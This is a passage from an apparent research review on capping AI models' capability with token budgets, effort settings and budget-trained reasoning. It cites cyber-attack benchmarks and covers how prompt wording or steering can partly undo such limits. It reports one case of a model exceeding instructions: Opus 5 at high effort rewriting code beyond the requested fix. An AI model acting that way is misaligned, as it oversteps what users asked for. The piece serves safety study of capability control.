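The Last Ones offers a check on this, since AISI ran older models on it too. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by at most 59%. The best single run reached step 22, which AISI put at about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole attack. (AISI later raised the 14 hours to about 20.)

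Eighteen months of new models multiplied the number of steps completed by almost six, while ten times the tokens multiplied it by at most 1.6, a 59% gain. How strongly the budget adjusts capability depends on which model's budget changes. AISI found that steps completed rise linearly with the logarithm of tokens. If GPT-4o gained the full 59% on its 1.7 steps, it would complete one extra step per tenfold increase in tokens and need eight such increases to match Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 gained 59% on its 9.8 steps, it would complete 5.8 extra steps per tenfold increase. On the same line, cutting its budget 25-fold, to about 400,000 tokens, would bring it down to GPT-4o's level.

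These calculations assume that the largest gain applies to both models and that the line continues well below the budgets AISI reported, so the 400,000 figure is only a rough guide. Reducing a strong model's capability is far easier than increasing a weak model's, and this probably holds even if those assumptions are wrong. A developer needs to reduce capability when a model turns out stronger than intended.

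A newer model on a small budget still differs from the older one. McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between generations into three parts: reach, the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs; reliability, how often it solves those tasks; and efficiency, how few tokens it needs for them. Cutting tokens could exactly undo the improvement if newer models were only more efficient, because each new curve would be the old one shifted to the left. But newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and greater reliability on five, while they used significantly fewer tokens on only four. On capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the gains in reach were mostly on harder tasks.

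A new model that matches the average score of an older, well-understood model won't necessarily have the same strengths and weaknesses. Even with a small budget, it may solve some tasks that its predecessor couldn't solve at any budget McFadyen and colleagues tried, and fail at others that its predecessor could do. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

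### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

The steady gain from each doubling appears when results are averaged across tasks. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues examined individual tasks in two agent evaluations. They found that when a model can do a task, the number of tokens it needs varies little between runs on a logarithmic scale, so its chance of success stays near zero over most budgets and then climbs steeply within a narrow range. They treat a run as a random walk in which the model makes progress and has setbacks until it reaches the solution. Over a long task, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so successful runs are about the same length.

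A simple formula shows how abrupt tasks add up to a smooth average. Let task i have a threshold μᵢ, the logarithm (base 10) of the number of tokens at which the model has an even chance, and let σ be the spread around it. The chance of success with t tokens is then roughly

Pᵢ(t) = Φ((log₁₀ t − μᵢ)/σ),

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. Suppose a task's threshold is 10 million tokens and σ is 0.15. With 5 million tokens the model succeeds about 2% of the time, and with 20 million about 98%. Now take 100 such tasks with thresholds spread evenly, on the logarithmic scale, between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget crosses about ten thresholds, so the average rises by a steady 10 points, although most individual tasks hardly change.

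Thresholds may be spread out like this because tasks differ in length. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that AI agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer, even in the successful run that used the fewest tokens. Each increase in the budget lets agents complete another group of longer tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports a similar contrast between single tasks and averages for agents that worked on 134 tasks for 12 hours at a time. Single tasks showed long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and sometimes regressions, but the averages followed a smooth S-curve.

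A developer can therefore set a model's average score quite finely with a token budget, but the chance of success at a particular task tends to rise sharply over a narrow range of budgets. Within that range, a lower budget mostly makes the model less reliable rather than less capable. For example, a model that designs a working cyberattack in one run out of five can't safely be treated as unable to design one.

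The position of the switch is also hard to know in advance. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive model generations apart with 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens. Estimating a new model's general level therefore takes little compute, but it is hard to predict which new tasks the model will solve, and the minimal capable AI depends on which ones it does. The developer wants a budget above the threshold for useful safety research and below the thresholds for dangerous abilities. Such a budget exists only if the thresholds lie in that order, and average scores don't show whether they do.

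Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap stops long projects first and doesn't affect short ones. That helps if the danger comes from long, multi-step operations. But the cap also hinders safety research, which consists largely of long projects, and it doesn't stop short tasks that are dangerous.

### Longer thinking or longer tasks

In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt compares an AI's cost with what a person would charge for the same work, to distinguish inference scaling from spending more because the task is larger. A job that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much. Greenblatt expects an AI's cost to rise in proportion to task length at first too, until the AI nears the limit of its ability and each further gain costs much more. With a better model, cost can stay proportional for longer tasks. Greenblatt counts only the part of a gain that comes from spending more relative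 to the human cost as inference scaling.

Greenblatt illustrated this with invented data. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from extending the straight part, but he allowed for exceptions. For example, the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably did so in large part by using much more compute relative to human cost.

Ord thinks inference scaling has contributed more than training to recent AI gains. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord estimates both contributions by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably developed from. The first step is to estimate how well the reasoning model would do with only as many tokens as the older one used. Any advantage that remains comes from training, and the rest of its advantage comes from longer reasoning.

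| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A token limit could be a useful way to reduce a model's capability. By Ord's figures, it could remove 28 of the 34 points that separated the two models on MATH. Greenblatt's explanation, that the tasks got larger, can't account for the gains because the questions in these tests stay the same. But the figures cover only one pair of models from one company, when reasoning was new. Ord notes that the comparison between successive reasoning models matters more and that outsiders lack the data to make it.

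In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart of software tasks to calculate what an AI costs on long tasks per hour of human work it replaces. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour, the same as a human engineer, on 2-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at its full time horizon of 1.5 hours. Ord concluded that part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending that companies can't keep increasing. He considers the evidence moderate because the chart covers few models and METR may have overestimated the prices of OpenAI's models.

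This uses Greenblatt's measure, and the two largely agree on what happens near a model's limit. In Ord's example, the cost of running GPT-5 rises from about $10 to $240, or 25-fold, for tasks 2.7 times as long. Greenblatt guesses that in domains where answers are easy to check, a model might do tasks twice as long with 8 times the compute. At that rate, tasks 2.7 times as long would take 19 times the compute. They disagree about how much of the progress from one model to the next happened on this expensive part of the curve.

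AISI's hacking results fall in between. With 20 times the tokens, a model could complete tasks seven times as long, so the budget per hour of human work roughly tripled. Most of the increase went into larger tasks, as Greenblatt would expect, but not all of it. AISI also found that the minimum number of tokens a task needs grows no faster than the task's length, with a power-law exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, which supports Greenblatt's view. However, AISI's rounded examples suggest faster growth, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, which is perhaps 1,000 times the tokens for 60 times the length. AISI described the full analysis as forthcoming, so this evidence can't settle the argument yet.

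Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's case but doubts that costs will stay high. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million to reach that score in December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more. A company that keeps the same token cap when it changes models may therefore let capability rise without noticing. To prevent this, it would have to test again and lower the cap with each new model.

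### Plateaus in pooled data

AISI's curves track the same model as it works for longer, whereas each point on the curves in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis of public test results averages the best runs of different models. This difference could explain why AISI's curves rise while Ruiloba Portilla's level off, and sometimes fall, beyond some number of tokens in every release period. The models that use the most tokens aren't always the strongest, and some produce needlessly long output. If they score lower than more concise models, the pooled curve turns down even though extra tokens may not have hurt any of them.

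The pooled curves also cover far smaller budgets. They come from four question-and-answer benchmarks, which don't involve long work on a computer. Even the less-trained models needed only 1.6 million tokens on GPQA Diamond, or at most about 8,000 for each of its 198 questions, while AISI allowed at least 5 million on a single task. A model that has worked out a multiple-choice answer has little use for more tokens, but a model attacking a network can use them to scan another machine or try another password.

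HLE is the most useful comparison because it appears in both sets of data. McFadyen and colleagues found no plateau below 64,000 tokens for any model. Without feedback, five of the six models plateaued between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Opus 4 was one of them, but with feedback it was still improving at 5 million. The questions and the model were the same, so the plateau depended partly on what the model learned about its wrong answers.

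Performance also plateaus on long tasks. The METR curves that Ord used level off for most models on the chart, and AISI warned in March that the steady gains in hacking might not extend to all software work. METR (2026) has since tested agents on a real problem in AI research, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. It measured the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person spending the same amount. In preliminary runs that cost over $10,000, the estimates were only $0 to $3,000. The agents may have kept improving beyond that, but people would have made better use of the money.

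According to AISI, the differences arise because extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and help little where feedback is weak or missing. If so, a token cap would reduce a model's ability to hack more than its ability to give advice, which might suit a developer who wants a cautious adviser. Alignment research needs both kinds of work. Writing and running experiments gives a model plenty of feedback, so a tight cap would slow that work a lot. Judging whether an argument about a future AI's motives is sound gives almost no feedback, so a model might stop improving at that task with a budget still too small for the experiments.

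## What the effort settings of released models show

AISI cut its models off at exact numbers of tokens. Companies that sell access to models mostly offer a less exact control, the effort setting, and they or outside testers publish scores at different levels. These scores cover newer models than AISI's experiments did, and show how far a publicly available setting can lower a new model's performance towards its predecessor's.

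### What changes with effort

*Effort*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, describes a setting that affects everything its Claude models generate, including reasoning, replies and calls to tools such as a search engine. At low effort, Claude reasons less, and on simple problems it may not reason at all. It also makes fewer tool calls and starts work without explaining a plan. At high effort, it makes more tool calls and may add detailed summaries and more comments in its code. But with Opus 5 and Fable 5.2, lower effort reduces reasoning without reliably shortening the reply, so customers who want short answers have to ask for them.

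OpenAI describes its setting more narrowly, as guidance on how much the model should think. Peter Mühlbacher of the AI research company FutureSearch encountered this difference during an evaluation. He reported in *Caution* (2026) that Opus 4.6 at low effort seemed to ignore instructions about when and how to search the web, and that medium was the lowest setting at which it followed them. Anthropic similarly warns that at low effort and with long instructions, its small model Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check.

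This side effect is a drawback for anyone who wants to limit an AI's capability by lowering its effort. An AI that does safety research should follow instructions and check its results. If low effort removes some of that care first, the model could become a worse researcher while still being able to cause harm that takes only a few steps.

### Effort compared with a fixed limit

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort Claude still thinks about problems that are hard enough, though less than it would at a higher setting. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* likewise describes Gemini's levels as relative guidelines. The number of tokens therefore depends on the problem as well as the setting. The wording of the prompt can also partly undo the setting. For customers who must keep Opus 4.7 at low effort, Anthropic suggests adding a sentence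 that tells the model to think carefully because the task needs several steps of reasoning.

All three companies also let customers cap the number of tokens in a response, including the reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Google's servers enforce this limit without changing how the model plans its thinking. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the customer gets a truncated or empty answer and still pays for the tokens. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. A tight limit thus tends to produce failed answers, at least from a model that hasn't learned to plan for it, whereas a low effort setting lets the model finish with less thinking.

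Customers used to have finer control. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says that customers can set Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking budget anywhere from 128 to 32,768 tokens, a 256-fold range, although the model may exceed the budget somewhat. Google replaced the token budget with a few named levels from Gemini 3 onwards. Anthropic made a similar change, and Opus 4.7 and later models reject requests that specify a number of thinking tokens.

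| Models | Effort settings | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-5.6 | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | minimal, low, medium, high | medium |

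OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode, in which the model does more work before it gives a final answer. Customers can combine it with any effort level, which adds settings at the top of the range. The lowest settings, however, are disappearing from the strongest models. GPT-5.6 accepts "none" as an effort level, but GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra don't. Customers can switch off thinking on Opus 5 at high effort or below, but not on Opus 5.5 at any level.

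### How big the steps are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra at all five settings on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The scores and token counts below come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Effort | Score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
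| medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| high | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

The effort settings cover a narrow range. Astra uses 5.3 times as many tokens at max as at low, whereas AISI's budgets on hacking tasks differed twentyfold. At an exchange rate between 1.16 and 1.4, a 5.3-fold change in inference makes up for only a three- to fourfold change in training compute.

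The steps are also very uneven. Going from low to medium adds 9 points, almost two-thirds of the whole range, while the next three steps add 3, 0 and 2. Token use rises by about 77% in the first step and 68% in the last, from xhigh to max, so the main difference is that Astra gains far more from additional tokens when it has few.

Opus 5 shows the same pattern on AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, which gives agents Elo ratings for knowledge work. *Claude Opus 5*, a guide by the software company eesel AI, lists ratings of 1223 at low, 1470 at medium, 1606 at high, 1693 at xhigh and 1720 at max. Half of the 497-point range lies between the two lowest settings. On the usual Elo scale, medium would beat low in about 80% of comparisons, while max would beat xhigh in only about 54%.

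The published effort settings leave a wide gap toward the lower end of the scale, where a developer who wants to make a too-strong new model much less capable would most need small steps. Near the top, the settings are closer together, and a customer can give up a point or two of capability for a large saving. The company that trains the model could presumably add levels within the gap, since the five named settings exist for customers' convenience and are not a property of the network.

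### Whether generations overlap

Effort settings can fill the gap between two generations only if the new model at its lowest setting scores no higher than the old model at its highest. On some tests the new model stays well above that level. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, measures whether a model can complete business tasks from start to finish. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, reports that Opus 5 passed more of these tasks at its lowest setting than any other model did. Changing the effort setting therefore could not produce any score between the older models' best and Opus 5's worst. Anthropic's guide says more broadly that Fable 5's lower settings often beat earlier models at xhigh.

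Other tests do show an overlap. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5's rating of 1574 falls between those of Opus 5 at medium and high effort. Fable 5 is older but belongs to a larger and more expensive line, so the overlap is more between neighbouring products than between a model and its direct successor. At low effort, Opus 5 also fell below GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

On GDPval-AA v2, another test of knowledge work, Opus 5 has a rating of 1,862 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, has 1,595, according to claudefa.st's *Claude Opus 5*, an unofficial guide that copies figures from Anthropic's charts. Working from the same charts, eesel AI puts Opus 5's highest and lowest effort settings 407 points apart, with the highest using about eight times as many tokens. If 1,862 is the rating at the highest setting, the lowest setting rates about 1,455, or 140 points below Opus 4.8. The range between Opus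 5's effort settings would then be larger than the 267-point gap between the two generations.

GPT-6 Astra is a closer case. When Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested it in September, Astra scored 53 at max, 6 points more than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at the same setting, which puts Sol at 47. Astra also scored 52 at xhigh, 51 at high and 50 at medium, all above Sol's best. The table above comes from a later version of the index, on which Astra scored 9 points lower at low than at medium. If the drop was about that large in September, Astra at low would have scored around 41, well below Sol. The two generations therefore probably overlap only at Astra's low setting, and Sol's best score falls between Astra's scores at low and medium.

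Models separated by a smaller update overlap more. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, so moving up one generation had about the same effect as raising the effort by one setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* similarly advises customers who moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to test their old setting and the one below it, because the newer model can often match the older one's quality with fewer tokens.

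The type of task seems to matter as much as the size of the update. On AA-Briefcase, Opus 5 took 76 turns per task at high effort and 103 at max, so part of its higher rating came from working longer, an advantage it loses at low effort. On AutomationBench, the new model's lead may come more from choosing the right actions, which it would still do with little reasoning. AISI also found tasks that only the newer models solved. But neither company has published task-by-task results, so this explanation is a guess.

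### Scores that fall at the highest settings

More effort doesn't always help. Anthropic's charts, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, show Opus 5 scoring lower at max effort than at a lower setting on two coding tests, Frontier-Bench v0.1 and the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. On Frontier-Bench, the score drops one point, from a peak of 44.3 to 43.3 by claudefa.st's reading. Anthropic averaged five attempts at each task, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

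Later models also did not always score best at max effort. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Anthropic reported Opus 5.5's score at xhigh and GPT-6 Astra's at high, because each model scored best at that setting. The standard error for Opus 5.5 was 2.6 points, so this might also be noise. Still, if max were clearly better on these tests, it should have scored highest more often.

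One possible reason is that models do too much at high effort. Cheng-Yuan Lee, who develops the coding benchmark FrontierCode, told The Decoder that a fall there is to be expected. The benchmark grades both whether the code works and whether the model changed only what it had to. At higher effort, Opus 5 tends to rewrite surrounding code even when a small fix would do. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5 can overthink simple tasks at max effort.

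If Lee is right, the model scored lower at max because it did something more ambitious than the small fix it was asked for, even though it could have made that fix. A developer would then be wrong to read the falling curve as a natural ceiling on its capability. A model that exceeds its instructions when it has tokens to spare is also a safety concern.

In these figures, scores stay flat more often than they fall as effort rises. Anthropic tells customers that Fable 5.2 achieves most of its gain by high effort, and that further gains are uneven and depend on the task. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports the same pattern on two tests of reasoning that use unfamiliar puzzles. Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max. ARC-AGI-1 had little room left for improvement, so it can't show whether the extra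 effort made the model more capable.

### Comparing settings across models

The same effort setting allows different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and changed the levels again for Sonnet 5.5. It advises customers to retest all the settings each time. A company that restricted its AI to medium would be allowing a different amount of thinking after each update. The default setting also changed from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports the same change for that model.

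Most of the evidence on overlap also comes from the companies that sell the models. They choose which benchmarks to show, and a release page is more likely to include AutomationBench, where the new model wins at every setting, than a test where its lowest setting loses to last year's model. Artificial Analysis is more independent, but it revises its index. Astra's score at max rose from 53 in September to 57 later, presumably because the tests had changed.

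Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while claudefa.st lists 62.7%. In Anthropic's Frontier-Bench tests, the older Opus 4.8 answered whenever a safety filter blocked a request to Opus 5 or Fable 5, so the effort curves for the newer models partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers.

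### Combining model size with effort

Comparing two models released together, such as gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, avoids much of this trouble. Each can run at low, medium or high effort, so the pair gives six capability levels. How well those levels fill the range depends on which model gains more from extra tokens. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, the larger model gained more on SciCode and the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench.

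Invented scores make the difference easier to see. Suppose the larger model starts 6 points ahead at low effort on both kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model gains more, as on SciCode | smaller | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| | larger | 26 | 31 | 36 |
| Smaller model gains more, as on tau2-bench | smaller | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| | larger | 26 | 29 | 32 |

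On the first kind of test, the smaller model scores almost the same at all three effort levels, and its best score is 4 points below the larger model's worst. Effort is therefore a useful adjustment only for the larger model, and no effort setting fills the gap between the two models. On the second kind, the two models' scores overlap. The smaller model at high effort beats the larger one at medium, and a developer can get nearly the same score from either model.

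Commercial models form bigger grids of this kind. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, at five effort settings each, make 20 combinations. Anthropic expects some of them to overlap, since it tells customers considering Haiku 5.5 at xhigh or max to compare it with Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI likewise markets GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as good as Astra for complex work. A cheaper model at high effort might therefore supply the missing level between Astra's low and medium settings. On tests that resemble SciCode, though, the cheaper model could stay below that gap even at its highest effort setting.

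## Training a model to reason within a fixed budget

An effort setting guides a model's token use only loosely, and a plain token limit can cut the model off before it answers. Researchers have found several ways to hold a model closer to a chosen length and still get an answer. Some act from outside while the model runs, and others change its weights. Changing the weights can leave a model unable to benefit much from extra tokens, so this kind of training might be a more lasting limit than a token budget.

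### Budget forcing

A reasoning model writes a special marker when it stops thinking and starts its answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this marker to control the length of the model's reasoning, a method they called budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, software inserts the marker when the model reaches its limit, sometimes with the words "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best guess so far. To lengthen it, the software replaces the marker with "Wait" whenever the model writes it, which often leads the model to check its work.

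Muennighoff and colleagues tried this on s1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that they had trained on 1,000 worked examples. Budget forcing kept all five of their test runs within the limit. Stating the limit in the prompt worked in only two of five, because the model couldn't count tokens reliably even after training. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before.

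Budget forcing is more reliable for shortening reasoning than for lengthening it. Adding "Wait" raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and adding it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

However, when Muennighoff and colleagues had the model attempt each problem repeatedly until its reasoning happened to fit a limit, accuracy rose as the limit fell. The tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, took 655 attempts on average. The researchers suspect that the model's reasoning is short when it finds the right approach immediately and long when it has to recover from mistakes.

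### Budget guidance

Budget forcing can stop a model in the middle of a thought. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, instead adjusted the probabilities of the model's next token so that its reasoning would tend to finish in time:

P(token, given that reasoning ends on time) ∝ P(token) × P(reasoning ends on time, given that token)

The model supplies the first factor on the right. A small second network supplies the other by estimating, from the model's internal state, how much reasoning would follow each possible token. Tokens that tend to start long detours become less likely. Li and colleagues made this adjustment only at the start of each paragraph, which added 0.6% to the running time, and they did not change the model's weights.

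On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, at least 75% of the model's reasoning traces stayed within each budget, and the median length was close to the target. The style of reasoning also changed with the budget. On one problem, the model used 260 tokens and didn't double-check its work when the budget was 300 tokens, but it used 602 tokens and did double-check when the budget was 600.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of thinking tokens in brackets. R1-7B and R1-32B are smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

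| Model and test | No limit | Budget forcing | Budget guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, AIME 2024 | 36.7 (4,446) | 16.7 (2,015) | 33.3 (2,046) |
| R1-32B, AIME 2024 | 72.6 (7,694) | 40.0 (2,936) | 56.7 (2,873) |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 73.3 (13,660) | 43.3 (4,010) | 50.0 (3,981) |
| R1-7B, GPQA Diamond | 49.1 (5,838) | 39.9 (1,895) | 49.0 (1,704) |
| R1-7B, LiveCodeBench | 26.9 (3,509) | 28.8 (1,135) | 29.4 (1,138) |

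With about 2,000 tokens, R1-7B solved ten AIME problems under guidance and five under forcing. Its capability therefore depends on how the reasoning is steered as well as on the number of tokens. A developer who tested a model with budget forcing could badly underestimate what it can do at the same length with better steering. On LiveCodeBench, cutting the reasoning by two-thirds didn't lower the score, so a budget in that range wouldn't limit R1-7B's programming.

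### Control tokens

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, argued that a model needs reminders of its budget as it works. Their software inserts a control token after each eighth of the budget to mark how much remains. They first taught models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters what these tokens mean, using 41,000 training examples. In the reinforcement learning that followed, 70% of the reward depended on a correct answer, 15% on format and 15% on length. The length reward fell to zero for a response that overran its budget by a quarter.

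The smaller model finished within budget on 80% of MATH-500 problems at 2,000 tokens, and on 95% to 97% at budgets from 4,000 to 10,000. The software cut off the rest. As the budget increased from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.4% on MATH-500 and from 16% to 29% on the 2024 AIME. The untrained model was about as accurate on AIME as the trained one at every budget, so on hard problems the training mostly taught the model to keep to its budget.

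Wen and colleagues lowered the training budget in stages from 6,000 tokens to 2,000. After the last stage, MATH-500 accuracy at 10,000 tokens had fallen from 87.2% to 85.2%. A final round that mixed all the budgets raised it to 87.4%. Each difference is about ten questions and may be due to chance, but later work found much larger losses after training with a single tight budget.

Other researchers have trained models to follow a budget stated only in the prompt. *L1* (2025) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for matching a requested length or staying under it. The Korean company Naver adapted that reward for one of its own models, which it trained with five budgets, doubling from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens (*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report*, 2025). Stating the budget in the prompt gives finer control than a few named effort settings, but anyone who writes the prompt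 can ask for the largest budget.

### How a cap in training shortens reasoning

Developers also limit length during reinforcement learning simply to save compute. They cap the number of tokens in each rollout, which is one attempt by the model at a training problem. A program usually gives a rollout 1 point if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A rollout that reaches the cap before giving a final answer therefore gets 0, however good its reasoning was.

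GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, has the model generate several rollouts for each problem, then makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. It adjusts each score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that two rollouts out of eight finish with the right answer and score 1, while the token cap cuts off the other six, which score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two short rollouts get +1.73 and the six long ones get −0.58. Training makes all six long rollouts less likely, even though four of them might have reached the right answer with more tokens.

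If the cap cuts off all eight rollouts, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that failed this way with a cap of 256 tokens. A cap of 1,024 cut off only about 3% of rollouts, and the model learned the task. Developers therefore can't use this method to train a model directly to a very small budget.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) expresses the pressure towards shorter reasoning in a formula. For any problem,

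average reward = P(finishing within the cap) × accuracy of the rollouts that finish.

Training can increase the reward by making rollouts more likely to finish or by making finished rollouts more accurate. In the Skywork run, an 8k-token cap initially cut off about 40% of rollouts. Over the first 100 steps, the average reward rose mainly because more rollouts finished, while accuracy among the finished ones fell sharply. *PAEC* (2026) reports a similar adaptation to a cap of 3,072 tokens, which cut off about a tenth of responses at the start of training and fewer later.

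### What happens when the model gets more tokens

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested whether models trained under a token cap can still use more tokens afterwards. They trained three small models with GRPO on mathematics problems, using two caps per model and three random seeds per cap. They tested the trained models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME with a range of budgets. "Base" in the table means the same model before this training.

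| Model and training cap | Accuracy at the cap, base → trained | Accuracy at the largest budget, base → trained | Average tokens at the largest budget, base → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4k | 1.1% → 35.9% | 78.3% → 48.1% | 27,300 → 5,000 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8k | 7.8% → 50.2% | 78.3% → 53.7% | 27,300 → 6,200 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 1k | 0% → 10.9% | 41.1% → 16.3% | 6,900 → 1,100 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 2k | 1.1% → 15.9% | 41.1% → 20.6% | 6,900 → 1,900 |
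| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 1k | 3.3% → 26.7% | 59.4% → 34.1% | 6,100 → 1,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 2k | 23.3% → 35.9% | 59.4% → 46.3% | 6,100 → 2,000 |

The largest budget was 64k tokens for Qwen and 16k for the other two. Trained with a 4k cap, Qwen scored 34.8 points above its base model at 4k and 30.2 points below it at 64k. All 18 training runs showed the same reversal. The trained models rarely reasoned for longer when given a much larger budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, because the training cap has become part of how the model behaves.

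The limit is above the training cap. The 4k-trained Qwen still improved by 12 points when it had more than 4k tokens, and at 16k it beat its base model by 47.6% to 38.9%. It fell behind the base model somewhere between 16k and 32k. A developer who tested it only near its training cap would see a large improvement and miss the loss at 32k.

Training on puzzles from 104 computer-generated environments had a similar effect on AIME scores. Qwen gained 31.1 points at its 4k cap and lost 25.0 at 64k. Gemma gained 21.7 at 2k and lost 15.0 at 16k. Nemotron gained only 0.6 at 2k but lost 10.6 at 16k.

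The mathematics training limited the models less in science and programming than in mathematics. At 64k tokens, the 8k-trained Qwen was only 2.2 points below its base model on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, and 1.0 below on LiveCodeBench, a programming one. The 4k-trained Qwen lost about 9 points on each. Gemma lost 1.0 to 1.3 points on GPQA and 5.1 to 8.2 on LiveCodeBench. Nemotron lost 4.2 to 9.0 points on LiveCodeBench but gained 1.0 to 4.0 on GPQA. A developer who trained a model on mathematics to reason within a budget couldn't assume that the limit would be equally strong on other tasks, such as hacking.

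The small loss on LiveCodeBench is partly misleading, though, because the base Qwen hadn't finished 45% of its answers even at 64k, and each of those counted as wrong. When Zavidnyi and colleagues made it answer at the 64k limit, its score rose from 44.4% to 54.3%. The 8k-trained model scored 43.4%, so the real gap was probably closer to 11 points than to 1.

### Which parts of the training matter

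Zavidnyi and colleagues then changed one part of the 8k Qwen training at a time. Scores here are percentage-point differences from the base model on AIME.

| Training | At 8k | At 64k |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | +34.2 | −24.2 |
| Ignore rollouts that reach the cap | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty for rollouts near the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
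| Make unfinished rollouts give an answer, and score it | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Different adjustment for response length (Dr.GRPO) | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Weak penalty for moving away from the base model | +37.9 | −22.5 |
| Stronger penalty of the same kind | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| No reinforcement learning: imitate naturally short solutions | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| No reinforcement learning: imitate solutions cut off at 4k | +9.3 | −38.4 |

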